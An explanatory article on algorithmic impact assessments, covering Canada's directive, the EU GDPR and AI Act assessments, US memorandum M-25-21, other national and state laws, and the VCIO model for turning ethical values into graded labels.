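# Algorithmic impact assessments: how they score AI systems against ethical standards

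## What an algorithmic impact assessment is

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured, documented examination of what an automated system is likely to do to people. The organisation that plans to use the system normally carries it out before the system goes live, and repeats it as the system changes. Most existing rules and proposals concern public bodies, which use software to help decide who gets a benefit or a permit.

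An immigration office with more visa applications than its officers can read closely might buy software that sends simple cases to a fast queue and complex ones to a slow queue. An officer would still make every final decision, but an assessor would ask whether officers review the fast-queue files afresh or mostly approve them because the software put them there. The assessor would also ask which past cases the software learned from, and whether nationality, or some detail that correlates with it, affects the sorting. Other questions would be how long the effects of a wrong refusal last, whether anyone can undo them, and whether the office can explain to a refused applicant what part the software played.

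When Canada's federal government was designing its questionnaire in 2018, Corriveau's *The Government of Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment* gave sample questions on whether a system prioritises files or makes decisions end to end, how much discretion the decision leaves, and where people can take a complaint. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) reports that a British charity for immigrants and the legal group Foxglove brought a case to force an investigation into whether the Home Office's visa algorithms discriminated by race. In an algorithmic impact assessment, officials ask such questions before the software is used on any applicant.

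An algorithmic impact assessment usually examines an automated decision system, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The sorting software fits this definition even though an officer makes the final decision. The assessment itself has no single agreed definition. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes "algorithmic impact assessment" as an umbrella term for a range of processes and documents. The Canadian directive defines it as a framework for understanding and reducing risks and for matching oversight to the type of system. *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 study by the New York research institute Data & Society, adds that an impact assessment documents an undertaking, evaluates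 the impacts it might cause and assigns responsibility for them.

Data & Society distinguishes impacts, which assessors can measure, from the harms people suffer. If a hiring algorithm makes more errors about women than about men, the impact is the difference in error rates, and the harm is that a woman unfairly loses the job. Assessors work with impacts because institutions can count them and act on them, but these measurements may stop reflecting the harms. Data & Society therefore wants assessors to identify the harms first and only then choose what to measure.

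### Audits, product checks, benchmarks and registers

Several other instruments examine or describe AI systems, and their names overlap. "Audit" is the most confusing. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds no settled meaning for "algorithmic audit" and notes that a law using the word "audit" may refer to a self-assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2020 report offers a workable division. Auditors examine a system that already exists, usually one in use, and often do so from outside. In a bias audit, they test one hypothesis by comparing the system's inputs with its outputs. For their study "Gender Shades", Buolamwini and Gebru ran photographs through three commercial face-analysis products, without help from the companies, and found that the products misclassified darker-skinned women most often. A regulatory inspection is broader, covers compliance with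 a whole body of rules, and requires the cooperation of the organisation being inspected.

An impact assessment, by contrast, starts before deployment and is done inside the organisation, where the assessor can see plans and documents that outsiders can't. It also covers more than a bias audit, because how officers use the software matters as much as the software itself. Its obvious weakness is that the assessor often works for the people who want the system. The two methods can be combined. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) treats audits as a possible part of an impact assessment.

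Researchers also study a system's effects after it is in use, which the institute calls an algorithmic impact evaluation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the child welfare office introduced a risk-scoring tool in 2016. Two years later, Stanford researchers compared outcomes for children before and after its introduction. They found that decisions to investigate a family had become moderately more accurate, while decisions not to investigate had become slightly less accurate. No assessor could have established these effects in advance, which is one reason to repeat assessments once a system is running.

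The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act as demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements for such systems. This assessment covers the product as its provider built it. But offices that buy the same sorting software may use it on different applicants and with different amounts of supervision, and an impact assessment can examine how one particular office uses it.

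A benchmark is narrower still. It is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare the performance of models. Suppose the visa software agrees with experienced officers on 95 per cent of test files. That result is useful, but it doesn't show which applicants make up the other 5 per cent or whether the officers were fair. Data & Society describes a "specification dilemma", in which algorithmic systems can cause harm both by failing to work as specified and by working exactly as specified. A false match by facial recognition software can lead to a wrongful arrest, but even a perfectly accurate system can frighten people away from a demonstration. Performance figures can expose only the first of these problems. Impact assessment can also start earlier, at the scoping stage, whereas performance testing begins only with modelling and design, according to the UK government's *Portfolio of AI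 assurance techniques*.

An AI register is a publicly accessible database that documents algorithmic systems (*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, 2026). Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries and notes that Canada's impact assessment mainly comes before a system is used, whereas the register discloses systems that departments are developing or already running. A system can be in the register without having been assessed, because the duty to assess covers only software that takes part in administrative decisions.

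### From environmental statements to Canada's directive

Algorithmic impact assessments are modeled on environmental ones. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required federal agencies to assess how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and to report their findings in an environmental impact statement. Over the following decades, lawsuits, further legislation and scholarship expanded the list of relevant impacts. A statement for a single project may now cover chemical pollution, traffic, archaeological remains and habitat loss.

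Governments next applied impact assessments to privacy. The US E-Government Act of 2002 required federal agencies to carry out privacy impact assessments, in which they record how they collect, handle and protect personal information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, introduced the data protection impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data.

Researchers disagree about how well environmental impact assessments, the model for algorithmic ones, have worked. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, concede that they have not solved environmental degradation, but credit them with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public. Watkins and colleagues are more wary, citing research that found the American procedure ended up making it easier for development projects to go ahead, and a study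 that describes the World Bank's assessments as a way of "greenwashing" destructive projects. Both views could be right, because a procedure can teach an agency to consider a value and also give it paperwork for a decision it had already made.

Reisman and colleagues wrote for the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, and their proposal of April 2018 brought the idea to public agencies that use automated decision systems. They thought data protection assessments insufficient for the purpose, since organisations need not share them with the public and no outside researcher reviews them. Their process has five steps:

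1. Pre-acquisition review. The agency examines the system before it commits itself, while the public and elected officials can still object. This applies to gifts as well as purchases. The company Palantir had given its analytics platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council.
2. Initial disclosure. The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system and describes each system it has or wants. It assesses each one for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities affected, and it proposes a plan for giving outside researchers access.
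3. Comment period. Members of the public respond to the disclosure, and the agency can be asked for more information or shown new evidence.
4. Due process challenge period. If the agency has skipped a requirement, or its self-assessment has missed a serious concern, people can take the matter to an oversight body or to court.
5. Renewal. The agency repeats the assessment on a regular schedule, for example every two years, with a lighter update where nothing significant has changed.

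The proposal includes the fourth step to keep assessments from becoming "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". None of the five steps produces a number.

Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for the federal government, introduced its directive in 2019. The directive makes a senior official in each department responsible for completing an assessment before a system goes into production and for publishing the result. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes Canada as having followed AI Now's recommendation, and both approaches include self-assessment, publication and regular updates. Corriveau explained that the government wanted an electronic survey instead of the text-heavy assessments of the past, so that researchers and civil society could compare systems in a standard way. The answers add up to a score, which places the system in one of four impact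 levels, and the level determines what the department must do. The directive has no equivalent of AI Now's comment period, and it offers clients recourse against the decision but not against the assessment.

The designers struggled with scoring from the start. Corriveau called it "currently our greatest challenge" and reported that the team had built two scoring systems, neither of them optimal. In February 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* still reported only one known algorithmic impact assessment protocol in use, the Canadian one.

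### Risk scores and conformity scores

Here, a system is aligned with ethical standards if, in use, it conforms to a written set of values, principles or rights. In AI research, "alignment" more often means that a model pursues the goals its makers intended. A system can be aligned in one sense but not the other. The visa software may clear the backlog, exactly as its makers wanted, and still breach a rule against discrimination by nationality.

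Scores come in two sorts as well. A risk score is a number for how much harm a system could do. A conformity score is a number or grade for how well a system meets a stated ethical standard. With invented figures, the visa software might receive both:

- Risk score: 70 out of 100, because a wrong refusal can keep a family apart for years and is hard to reverse.
- Conformity score: 90 out of 100 on non-discrimination, because the office tested for differences between nationalities and corrected nearly all it found.

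The two scores measure different things. The risk score reflects what is at stake for applicants, and a high one normally brings heavier duties, such as outside review or a human decision-maker. The conformity score reflects how well the office and its software meet the standard. A tool that assigns meeting rooms to staff would have a low risk score however carefully its makers built it, so a low score is not evidence of good conduct. Canada's four levels are risk scores, so a Level I rating ("little to no impact") mostly brings lighter duties and does not certify a system as ethical.

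The EU's term "conformity assessment" can also cause confusion. It refers to checking whether a product meets legal requirements. A conformity score, as the term is used here, measures how closely a system meets a standard, which need not be a law.

### The working parts

Frameworks differ a good deal in detail, but an assessment that uses a score has seven working parts, which come roughly in this order:

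1. The trigger is the rule or event that makes an assessment necessary, such as the visa office's plan to buy software that will influence its decisions.
2. The standard is the written set of values, principles or rights against which the assessor judges the system.
3. The questions turn the standard into things that someone can answer. A question or measurement whose answer counts as evidence that a value is respected is called an indicator.
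4. The score combines the answers into a number, a grade or a level.
5. The duties are what the organisation must do as a result, for instance train its officers or explain refusals.
6. The review is the check on the answers by someone other than the person who gave them, and the return to those answers when the system changes.
7. Publication lets people outside the organisation read the result.

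The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025), has a similar structure. Its clauses cover timing, thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, performing the assessment, analysing its results, reporting, approval and monitoring.

Data & Society drew up a longer list of ten components that it found in five older kinds of assessment: fiscal, environmental, human rights, data protection and privacy. Sources of legitimacy are the laws or accepted norms that give the process its authority. "Actors and forum" are the people who build or run the system and the body that can hold them responsible. The catalyzing event triggers an assessment, and the time frame sets when it happens. Public access lets outsiders see the documents, and public consultation gives them a chance to influence what the documents say. The next three components are the method, the assessors who apply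 it and the impacts they measure. The last is harms and redress, which covers the harm people actually suffer and the procedures for putting it right.

In one example from the study, the city council of Menlo Park, California, had to decide on a large building project in 2016. The developer was the actor and the council was the forum. A private consultancy, as assessor, calculated what the project would cost and earn the city, and the city put the report on its website. If the council decided wrongly, residents had no redress until the next election.

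The ten components do not include a score. The seven parts above include neither a forum nor redress, so an organisation could complete all seven without answering to anyone. Data & Society considers this the central danger. It follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in defining accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. When the visa office writes the questions, answers them and files the result, it is both actor and forum. A voluntary assessment may do some good, but by this definition it does not make the office accountable. Data & Society judged that none of the algorithmic impact assessments proposed or adopted by 2021 dealt adequately with all ten components.

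## Which systems must be assessed, and under what law

The rules that determine which software an organisation must assess have to be usable before anyone has studied the software's effects, so legislators have based them on features that an official can check at the outset. Some rules depend on what the software does, some on the field in which an organisation will use it, and some on the data it processes.

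### By function, by list and by data

Canada's directive covers software that plays a part in an administrative decision, whatever technique the software uses. If a permit office scores applicants with a fixed formula and rejects everyone below 60, the directive covers the formula just as it would a machine-learning model. A rule like this can cover uses of software that legislators didn't foresee. But it leaves out software that affects people without contributing to a decision about them, such as a benefits website's chatbot that might cost claimants money by giving them the wrong deadline.

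The EU's AI Act relies mainly on lists. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes. It also includes the examination of visa applications, so the visa office can look up the answer. But a use that isn't listed doesn't count as high-risk under the annex, however much harm it might do. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, gives an example in its preamble. Legislators warn there that biased tools for scoring applications for public permits and licences, which fall outside the high-risk category, can keep some groups from public services.

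Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must write down its reasons, show them to national authorities on request, and register the system. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate personal characteristics. A company selling visa-sorting software could therefore claim it only if the software does not profile applicants.

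The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to carry out an assessment when its processing of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. A hospital that pools patient records on a large scale to train a diagnostic model must do one, even before anyone makes a decision about a patient. A police force that assigns patrols by the total number of crimes in each district may process no personal data. If so, the GDPR requires no assessment, even if officers end up stopping far more people in one district than in another.

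The visa software meets all of these tests. It contributes to a decision, its use is on the EU list, and it evaluates applicants' personal data. A visa office in the EU will therefore have to complete two assessments of the same software once the AI Act's duties apply.

### The EU's two assessments

Article 35 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, always requires a data protection impact assessment in three cases: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale processing of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. Under the regulation as adopted, national data protection authorities publish lists of further cases. In the assessment, the organisation describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people and sets out its safeguards.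 Where appropriate, it also asks the people concerned for their views.

The GDPR does not require organisations to score their assessments or publish them. But if a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing, and the authority can prohibit it. A public body is normally exempt from doing an assessment if a law already provides for the processing and legislators assessed its effects when they adopted that law.

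The AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, whose standard is a list of legal rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, rather than the provider that built it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover critical infrastructure or most private employers, so a retailer that screens job applicants with a high-risk system need not assess the effect on their fundamental rights under this article.

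The deployer has to set out:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups likely to feel the effects
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer completes the assessment before first using the system and updates it when any of these elements changes. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, using a template that the EU's AI Office must develop. The regulator may waive this notification if it has allowed the system onto the market without the usual product check for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

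Article 27 does not require the regulator to approve the assessment, and the deployer gives no score. The deployer must plan for harm, but the article sets no level of risk at which it must abandon the system. Consultation is also optional. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's preamble, says only that deployers "could involve" relevant stakeholders. Under separate rules in the Act, public bodies must enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, so citizens will be able to read a summary of a benefits office's assessment. Systems for migration and law enforcement, such as a visa office's, go into a non-public part of the database without the summary.

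These requirements do not apply yet. Deployers of Annex III systems were to start complying on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to its preamble, the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise compliance.

If a provider put a system on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties in the European Union's regulation apply only once someone significantly changes its design. The exemption depends on when the first unit was sold, so a bank could buy an unchanged credit-scoring model in 2029 and still be exempt if another bank had bought the same model in November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age. Until then, a visa office could keep using old software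 without the rights assessment, though the GDPR would still apply.

### "High-impact" AI in US federal agencies

The United States has no general federal law of this kind, but the White House budget office sets rules for the government's own use of AI. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum numbered M-25-21, the office's director, Russell Vought (2025), required agencies to assess "high-impact" AI before deploying it. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country.

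The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and it exempts the intelligence agencies from the duty to assess. Its definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. The permit office's points formula would therefore need no assessment under the memorandum, although Canada's directive covers it. Small, short pilot projects are also exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

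The words "principal basis" narrow the scope further. Vought recognizes that AI can create risk when it "merely informs" a decision, but an agency has to assess such AI only if its output is a principal basis for that decision. For example, the memorandum's list includes pre-employment screening for federal jobs, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Such a tool would be much harder to exclude under Canada's wording, "assists or replaces".

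An American assessment contains some things that the European ones don't. Besides the effects on privacy and civil rights and the quality of the data, the agency records the costs, the savings, and the expected benefit compared with its existing process. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and sends comments to the official who decides whether to accept the risk, and that official has to sign. The agency must also reassess the system on a schedule and after significant changes.

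This assessment produces no score either. Agencies need not publish it, but they do publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The duty to act is stronger than in Article 27. An agency must stop a high-impact use if it cannot adequately reduce the risks or if the use lacks the required safeguards, which were due by 3 April 2026.

An agency can avoid the duties by obtaining a waiver or by deciding that its system isn't high-impact. The chief AI officer may waive a requirement after finding, in writing, that meeting it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has agencies report waivers alongside the inventory, and M-25-21 requires a public summary of each one. If an official decides that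 a use on the list of those presumed high-impact doesn't qualify, the official must document the reasons, and the agency publishes a summary of the decision. The memorandum requires neither step for a use that isn't on the list.

Waivers have been rare so far. When the deadline passed, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found one at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department waived the independent review even though it had classed the tool as not high-impact, which meant the memorandum did not require a review.

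Reclassification was easier to find. The Department of Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot products at its Oak Ridge laboratory out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may well be correct, since a general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone. But the agency that decides whether a system is high-impact is also the one that would have to assess it.

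AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 3,611 reported systems at 41 agencies, with 445 of them, about one in eight, labelled high-impact. These totals don't show whether agencies classify their systems properly. FedScoop found that agencies vary substantially in how they disclose high-impact uses. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, had identified no high-impact uses by April. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general told it in September to classify such uses better.

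### A treaty, South Korea and the American states

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on artificial intelligence for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it must adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. They must also consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium. The rules cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a state can choose whether to apply the convention's obligations or address the risks in another way. States may exempt activities that protect national security. The convention leaves the assessment procedure to national law, so it sets no score and no single rule on publication.

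South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lists high-impact fields, including health care, hiring and loan decisions. It directs companies offering AI in those fields to "endeavour" to assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand, but this is not a firm duty. Companies still have an incentive to do an assessment, because government bodies must give priority to products whose makers have done one when they decide what to buy.

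Several American states require assessments through privacy law. California's rules require businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, including in automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring or lending. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before 2026, and they then send summary information to the state's privacy regulator. The stated aim of the underlying statute is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits. In 2023, Connecticut directed its own agencies to assess the likely effects of AI systems before using them.

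Colorado went further and then reversed course. Its AI act of May 2024, one of the first comprehensive state AI laws, required companies to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and deployers of high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year. Critics said these obligations would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The legislature postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law, and a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The state's attorney general had also said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

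On 14 May Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law. The bill had passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. Robert Rodriguez, one of its sponsors, told CBS News that the old law "was pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new act. From 1 January 2027, a company whose software materially influences a decision, such as one about a job or a loan, must tell the person that it is using the software. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the software's part in plain language. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)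 noted in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the act's start.

Colorado's amended law no longer requires an annual assessment. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists it among the deleted duties, along with the duty of care and the risk management programmes. The new rights help a person who has already received a bad decision and is willing to contest it, but they do little to make a company look in advance for a pattern across thousands of decisions. Colorado's separate privacy act still requires a data protection assessment for some risky profiling of consumers.

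The table compares the duties. Unlike Canada's directive, none of these laws demands a score.

| Law | What triggers an assessment | Score required | Publication | Action on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | High-risk processing of personal data | No | No | Add safeguards; consult the regulator if a high risk remains |
| EU AI Act, Article 27, from 2 December 2027 | Listed high-risk use by certain deployers | No | Summary from public bodies, except for migration and law enforcement | Plan a response to harm; no duty to stop |
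| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI as a principal basis for a significant decision or action | No | Inventory and summaries of waivers, not the assessment | Reduce the risk or stop |
| Council of Europe convention | AI that may affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law | No | Left to each state | States must see that harmful effects are addressed |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Listed high-impact field; companies must only "endeavour" to assess | No | No | None set; assessed products get priority in public purchasing |
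| California's privacy rules | Certain risky uses of personal data | No | No; summary information to the regulator | Aim is to restrict processing whose risks outweigh its benefits |
| Colorado's 2026 act | None | No | No | No assessment to act on |

### The cost of assessing twice

Critics usually complain that these duties burden small organisations and make everyone write the same thing several times. EU legislators partly accepted this complaint. According to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, complying with the AI Act had proved more burdensome than expected, and small and medium-sized firms find administrative work especially hard. The preamble doesn't estimate the cost of an assessment. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors struggled with layers of AI guidance on top of ordinary purchasing rules. In particular, they couldn't easily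 tell when in the purchasing process the assessments were due.

The visa office's data protection assessment describes how the office handles applications, who might be harmed and what safeguards it has. Its fundamental rights assessment must include much of the same information. A town council with one data protection officer would probably give both documents to the same person. Most of the relief in the EU's amendment wouldn't help that council, because provisions such as simpler technical documentation are for companies. For local public authorities, the amendment does little more than instruct the Commission to consider their needs when it writes guidelines.

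Defenders of assessment reply that organisations can combine the documents, and the law increasingly lets them. The GDPR allows one assessment for a set of similar operations. Under Article 27's original wording, the rights assessment was to "complement" the data protection assessment where they overlapped. Under the new wording, the deployer may refer to relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in, and the AI Office's template must leave room for this where relevant. In his memorandum, Vought similarly tells agencies to draw on existing privacy assessments and to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks.

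Combining documents saves writing, but the deployer must still cover all six elements of Article 27. The visa office's data protection assessment might accurately describe how the office stores passport scans but not mention officers who approve whatever the software has put in the fast queue. If the office copies the old text and adds nothing, the rights assessment will also leave those officers out.

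In similar cases, Article 27 lets a deployer rely on an assessment it has already made or on one by the provider. This could remove most of the work for a small council. But relying on the provider's assessment is risky because it can't cover the council's own staff and applicants, the people the deployer's assessment is meant to consider.

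## How an ethical principle becomes a question with an answer

A law can require a benefits office to assess its software without explaining how an assessor would recognise fair or transparent software. Ethics guidelines seldom explain this either. By 2020 there were well over a hundred sets of AI ethics guidelines, and nearly all named values such as privacy, fairness and transparency, according to the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020). Organisations that wanted to follow the guidelines still didn't know what to do, and oversight bodies had nothing specific to check.

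The group included computer scientists, philosophers, engineers and social scientists. Its leaders were VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Several later standards build on the group's method for turning a value into something an assessor can observe.

### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

The group named its method the VCIO model, after four levels that branch like a tree:

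- A value is a general ethical concern, such as transparency.
- A criterion says what counts as fulfilling or violating the value. One criterion for transparency is that the organisation discloses where its data sets came from.
- An indicator is a question whose answer shows whether the system meets the criterion, for example "Is the data's origin documented?"
- Observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst. For this question they run from comprehensive logging of all the data to no documentation at all.

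In the group's example, transparency has three criteria and twelve indicators. Some indicators concern the model, such as whether anyone has used and tested it before, or whether the developers chose the simplest one that would work. Others concern who can get information about the system and whether those affected can understand it.

Someone has to make an ethical choice at every level, because the criteria, indicators and grades don't follow logically from the word "transparency". The AI Ethics Impact Group illustrates this with a lake. Everyone agrees that the water should be good, but the people who drink it want as little phosphate as possible, while the fishers want more because the fish do worse when there is very little. Both sides can get the same phosphate reading, and they will still disagree about whether it is a good one. The group concluded that the people concerned have to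 negotiate the criteria, indicators and grades as well as the values.

### From answers to a letter

The group proposed printing the results on a label like a refrigerator's energy label. It would give a letter, from A to as low as G, for each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. There would be no overall grade, so a buyer could see that a product has an A for privacy and a D for transparency and decide which matters more. Hallensleben (2023), who led the project at VDE, compared this kind of description with explicit ethical rules, such as a rule that a child is more important than an old person; a label doesn't settle questions of that sort.

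Each letter has to summarise many answers. The group considered averaging them, as a school averages marks, so that a good answer makes up for a bad one. It also considered setting minimum requirements, as water inspectors do, so that a bad phosphate level lowers the rating however good the salt level is. The group recommended minimum requirements because it regarded every indicator as necessary. If an office checks its software for bias and then ignores what it finds, the effect is the same as if it had never checked. The drawback is that a provider has little reason to improve one answer while another holds the grade down. The group suggested adding a plus sign to the letter to reward such improvements.

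These letters are conformity scores, and they stay the same wherever an organisation uses the system. Software that predicts reoffending would get the same letters whether officials used it to decide on parole or to plan support after release. The group therefore added a separate risk class, from 0 to 4, based on how much harm the system could do and how far people depend on its decision. A regulator could require systems in class 2, for example, to score at least a B on every value. Systems in class 0 need no label, and the group thought regulators should prohibit uses in class 4 whatever the system's label.

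### The VDE specification

The group warned that its sample questions were not detailed enough to use in the field. In April 2022, VDE published a fuller set as VDE SPEC 90012, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) wrote it with experts from companies including BASF, Siemens and SAP, from universities, and from the testing company TÜV Süd. The group had wanted all stakeholders to negotiate the grades, but VDE's procedure for such specifications does not require all of them to take part.

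The specification has five values instead of six. "Justice" became "fairness", and environmental sustainability became one of the criteria for fairness. Transparency again has twelve indicators, now under four criteria: documentation of the data, documentation of how the system operates, intelligibility, and access for outsiders.

The biggest change is that Hauschke and Hildebrandt average the grades, where the group had recommended minimum requirements. Each letter has a penalty score, starting with 0 for A and 1 for B. The assessor averages the scores of the indicators under a criterion, rounds the result and turns it back into a letter. An A and a B average 0.5, which rounds up to 1, so the criterion gets a B. The assessor then averages the criteria in the same way to grade the value.

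Some indicators override the others. If a "negative anchor" gets a G, the whole criterion gets a G, and if a "positive anchor" gets an A, the criterion gets an A. For example, the criterion on protecting personal data gets an A if the organisation can justify its view that a data set contains no personal data. Assessors may also skip certain questions that don't apply, such as those about human takeover when the system isn't designed for it. When a system uses several data sets of different quality, the worst one determines the answer.

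### Rating a benefits system for transparency

Suppose a city's benefits office uses software that compares new housing benefit claims with past ones and recommends approval or refusal. To grade the software's transparency, an assessor first considers who needs to know what. Inspectors need to know what the software learned from, and claimants need to know why the office refused them. This gives two criteria, documentation of the data and intelligibility to claimants. The assessor writes one indicator for each, with five possible answers loosely based on those in the specification.

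| Grade | Do records show where the training data came from? | Does the refusal letter explain the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Every data set has a full data sheet: who collected it, how, and how staff processed it | It gives the reasons in the individual case, and claimants from all the main groups have tested the wording |
| B | Every data set has a data sheet, but some have gaps | It gives the individual reasons, and claimants from some groups have tested the wording |
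| C | There are notes, but no data sheets | It gives the individual reasons, but no claimant has tested the wording |
| D | There is only a general description | It describes the software in general terms, without individual reasons |
| E | There are no records | It contains no explanation |

The assessor reads the data sheets, checks a few details with the departments that supplied the records and finds nothing missing, so the first answer is an A. The assessor then reads twenty refusal letters. Each states that a computer system compared the claim with earlier cases, but none mentions which fact counted against the claimant, so the second answer is a D.

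If A counts as 0 and E as 4, the average is 1.5, which rounds up to 2, and the software gets a C for transparency. If the lowest grade decides, as in the simplest version of minimum requirements, the same evidence gives it a D. Averaging lets the data sheets, which hardly any claimant will read, make up for letters that are useless to almost all of them. A negative anchor wouldn't have prevented this, because it applies only to an E, and the letters do contain an explanation, even if it doesn't help.

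The wording of the second question matters even more than the arithmetic. If the assessor had written "Has the office documented how the software reaches its recommendations?", a technical manual on the office's internal network would have earned an A, even though the claimants would have received the same letters.

### When a document counts as evidence

An indicator is valid if the answer depends on whether the organisation respects the value. Many indicators in VDE's specification depend at least partly on whether the organisation has written something down. For example, one environmental question is whether a report is available on the energy used to train the system. To get an A, the provider has to publish estimates by launch and later update them with the actual figures. A provider that used ten times as much energy as its competitor would get the same A if it published the same kind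 of report. By contrast, the question about data centres concerns the energy supply itself, and an A requires at least 99 per cent renewable energy.

Fairness presents a similar problem. Hauschke and Hildebrandt ask whether metrics to track fairness are in place. To get an A, an organisation must have several that cover the system's whole life, develop them with the groups concerned and make them public. But none of the possible answers specifies what the metrics must show. Suppose the benefits office publishes figures every three months showing that its software wrongly refuses single parents three times as often as other claimants. The office would still get full marks for this question. A separate question covers the analysis of bias in the data. A good answer includes measures to avoid harm, but the grade again depends largely on what the office has documented and released.

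Even on the question about extracting personal data, a system can get a little credit for a document. The lowest grade is for taking no measures. The next grade up is for a system from which people can easily extract personal data, but which has a public report explaining the risk. That report helps someone deciding whether to use the system, but not the people whose data are already in it.

The model's designers, the AI Ethics Impact Group, anticipated part of this problem. They warned in 2020 that assessing only an organisation's procedures may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. They therefore combined questions about procedures with questions about the system itself. They kept the procedural questions because people disagree about what justice requires in a particular case, and because the effects of software depend on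 how an organisation uses it. For example, testing the software alone would not reveal that caseworkers never read the files it recommends for refusal.

Another defence is that documents are necessary even if they aren't sufficient. Nobody can check the benefits software for bias without knowing which past claims it learned from. This is a good reason to ask for data sheets, but it supports the group's minimum requirements much better than VDE's averages. If every indicator is a necessary condition, an excellent answer about paperwork should not make up for a poor one about what happens to claimants.

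According to the University of Stuttgart, Kaminski, one of the group's members, also counted among the concept's strengths that people can understand how a rating is reached. A critic can look up the question about energy reports, see that it rewards publication, and propose a better one, which would be impossible with an expert's unexplained verdict. However, a claimant who sees only the letter on a label can't do this, so the defence works only if the organisation also publishes its answers.

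### Later uses of the model

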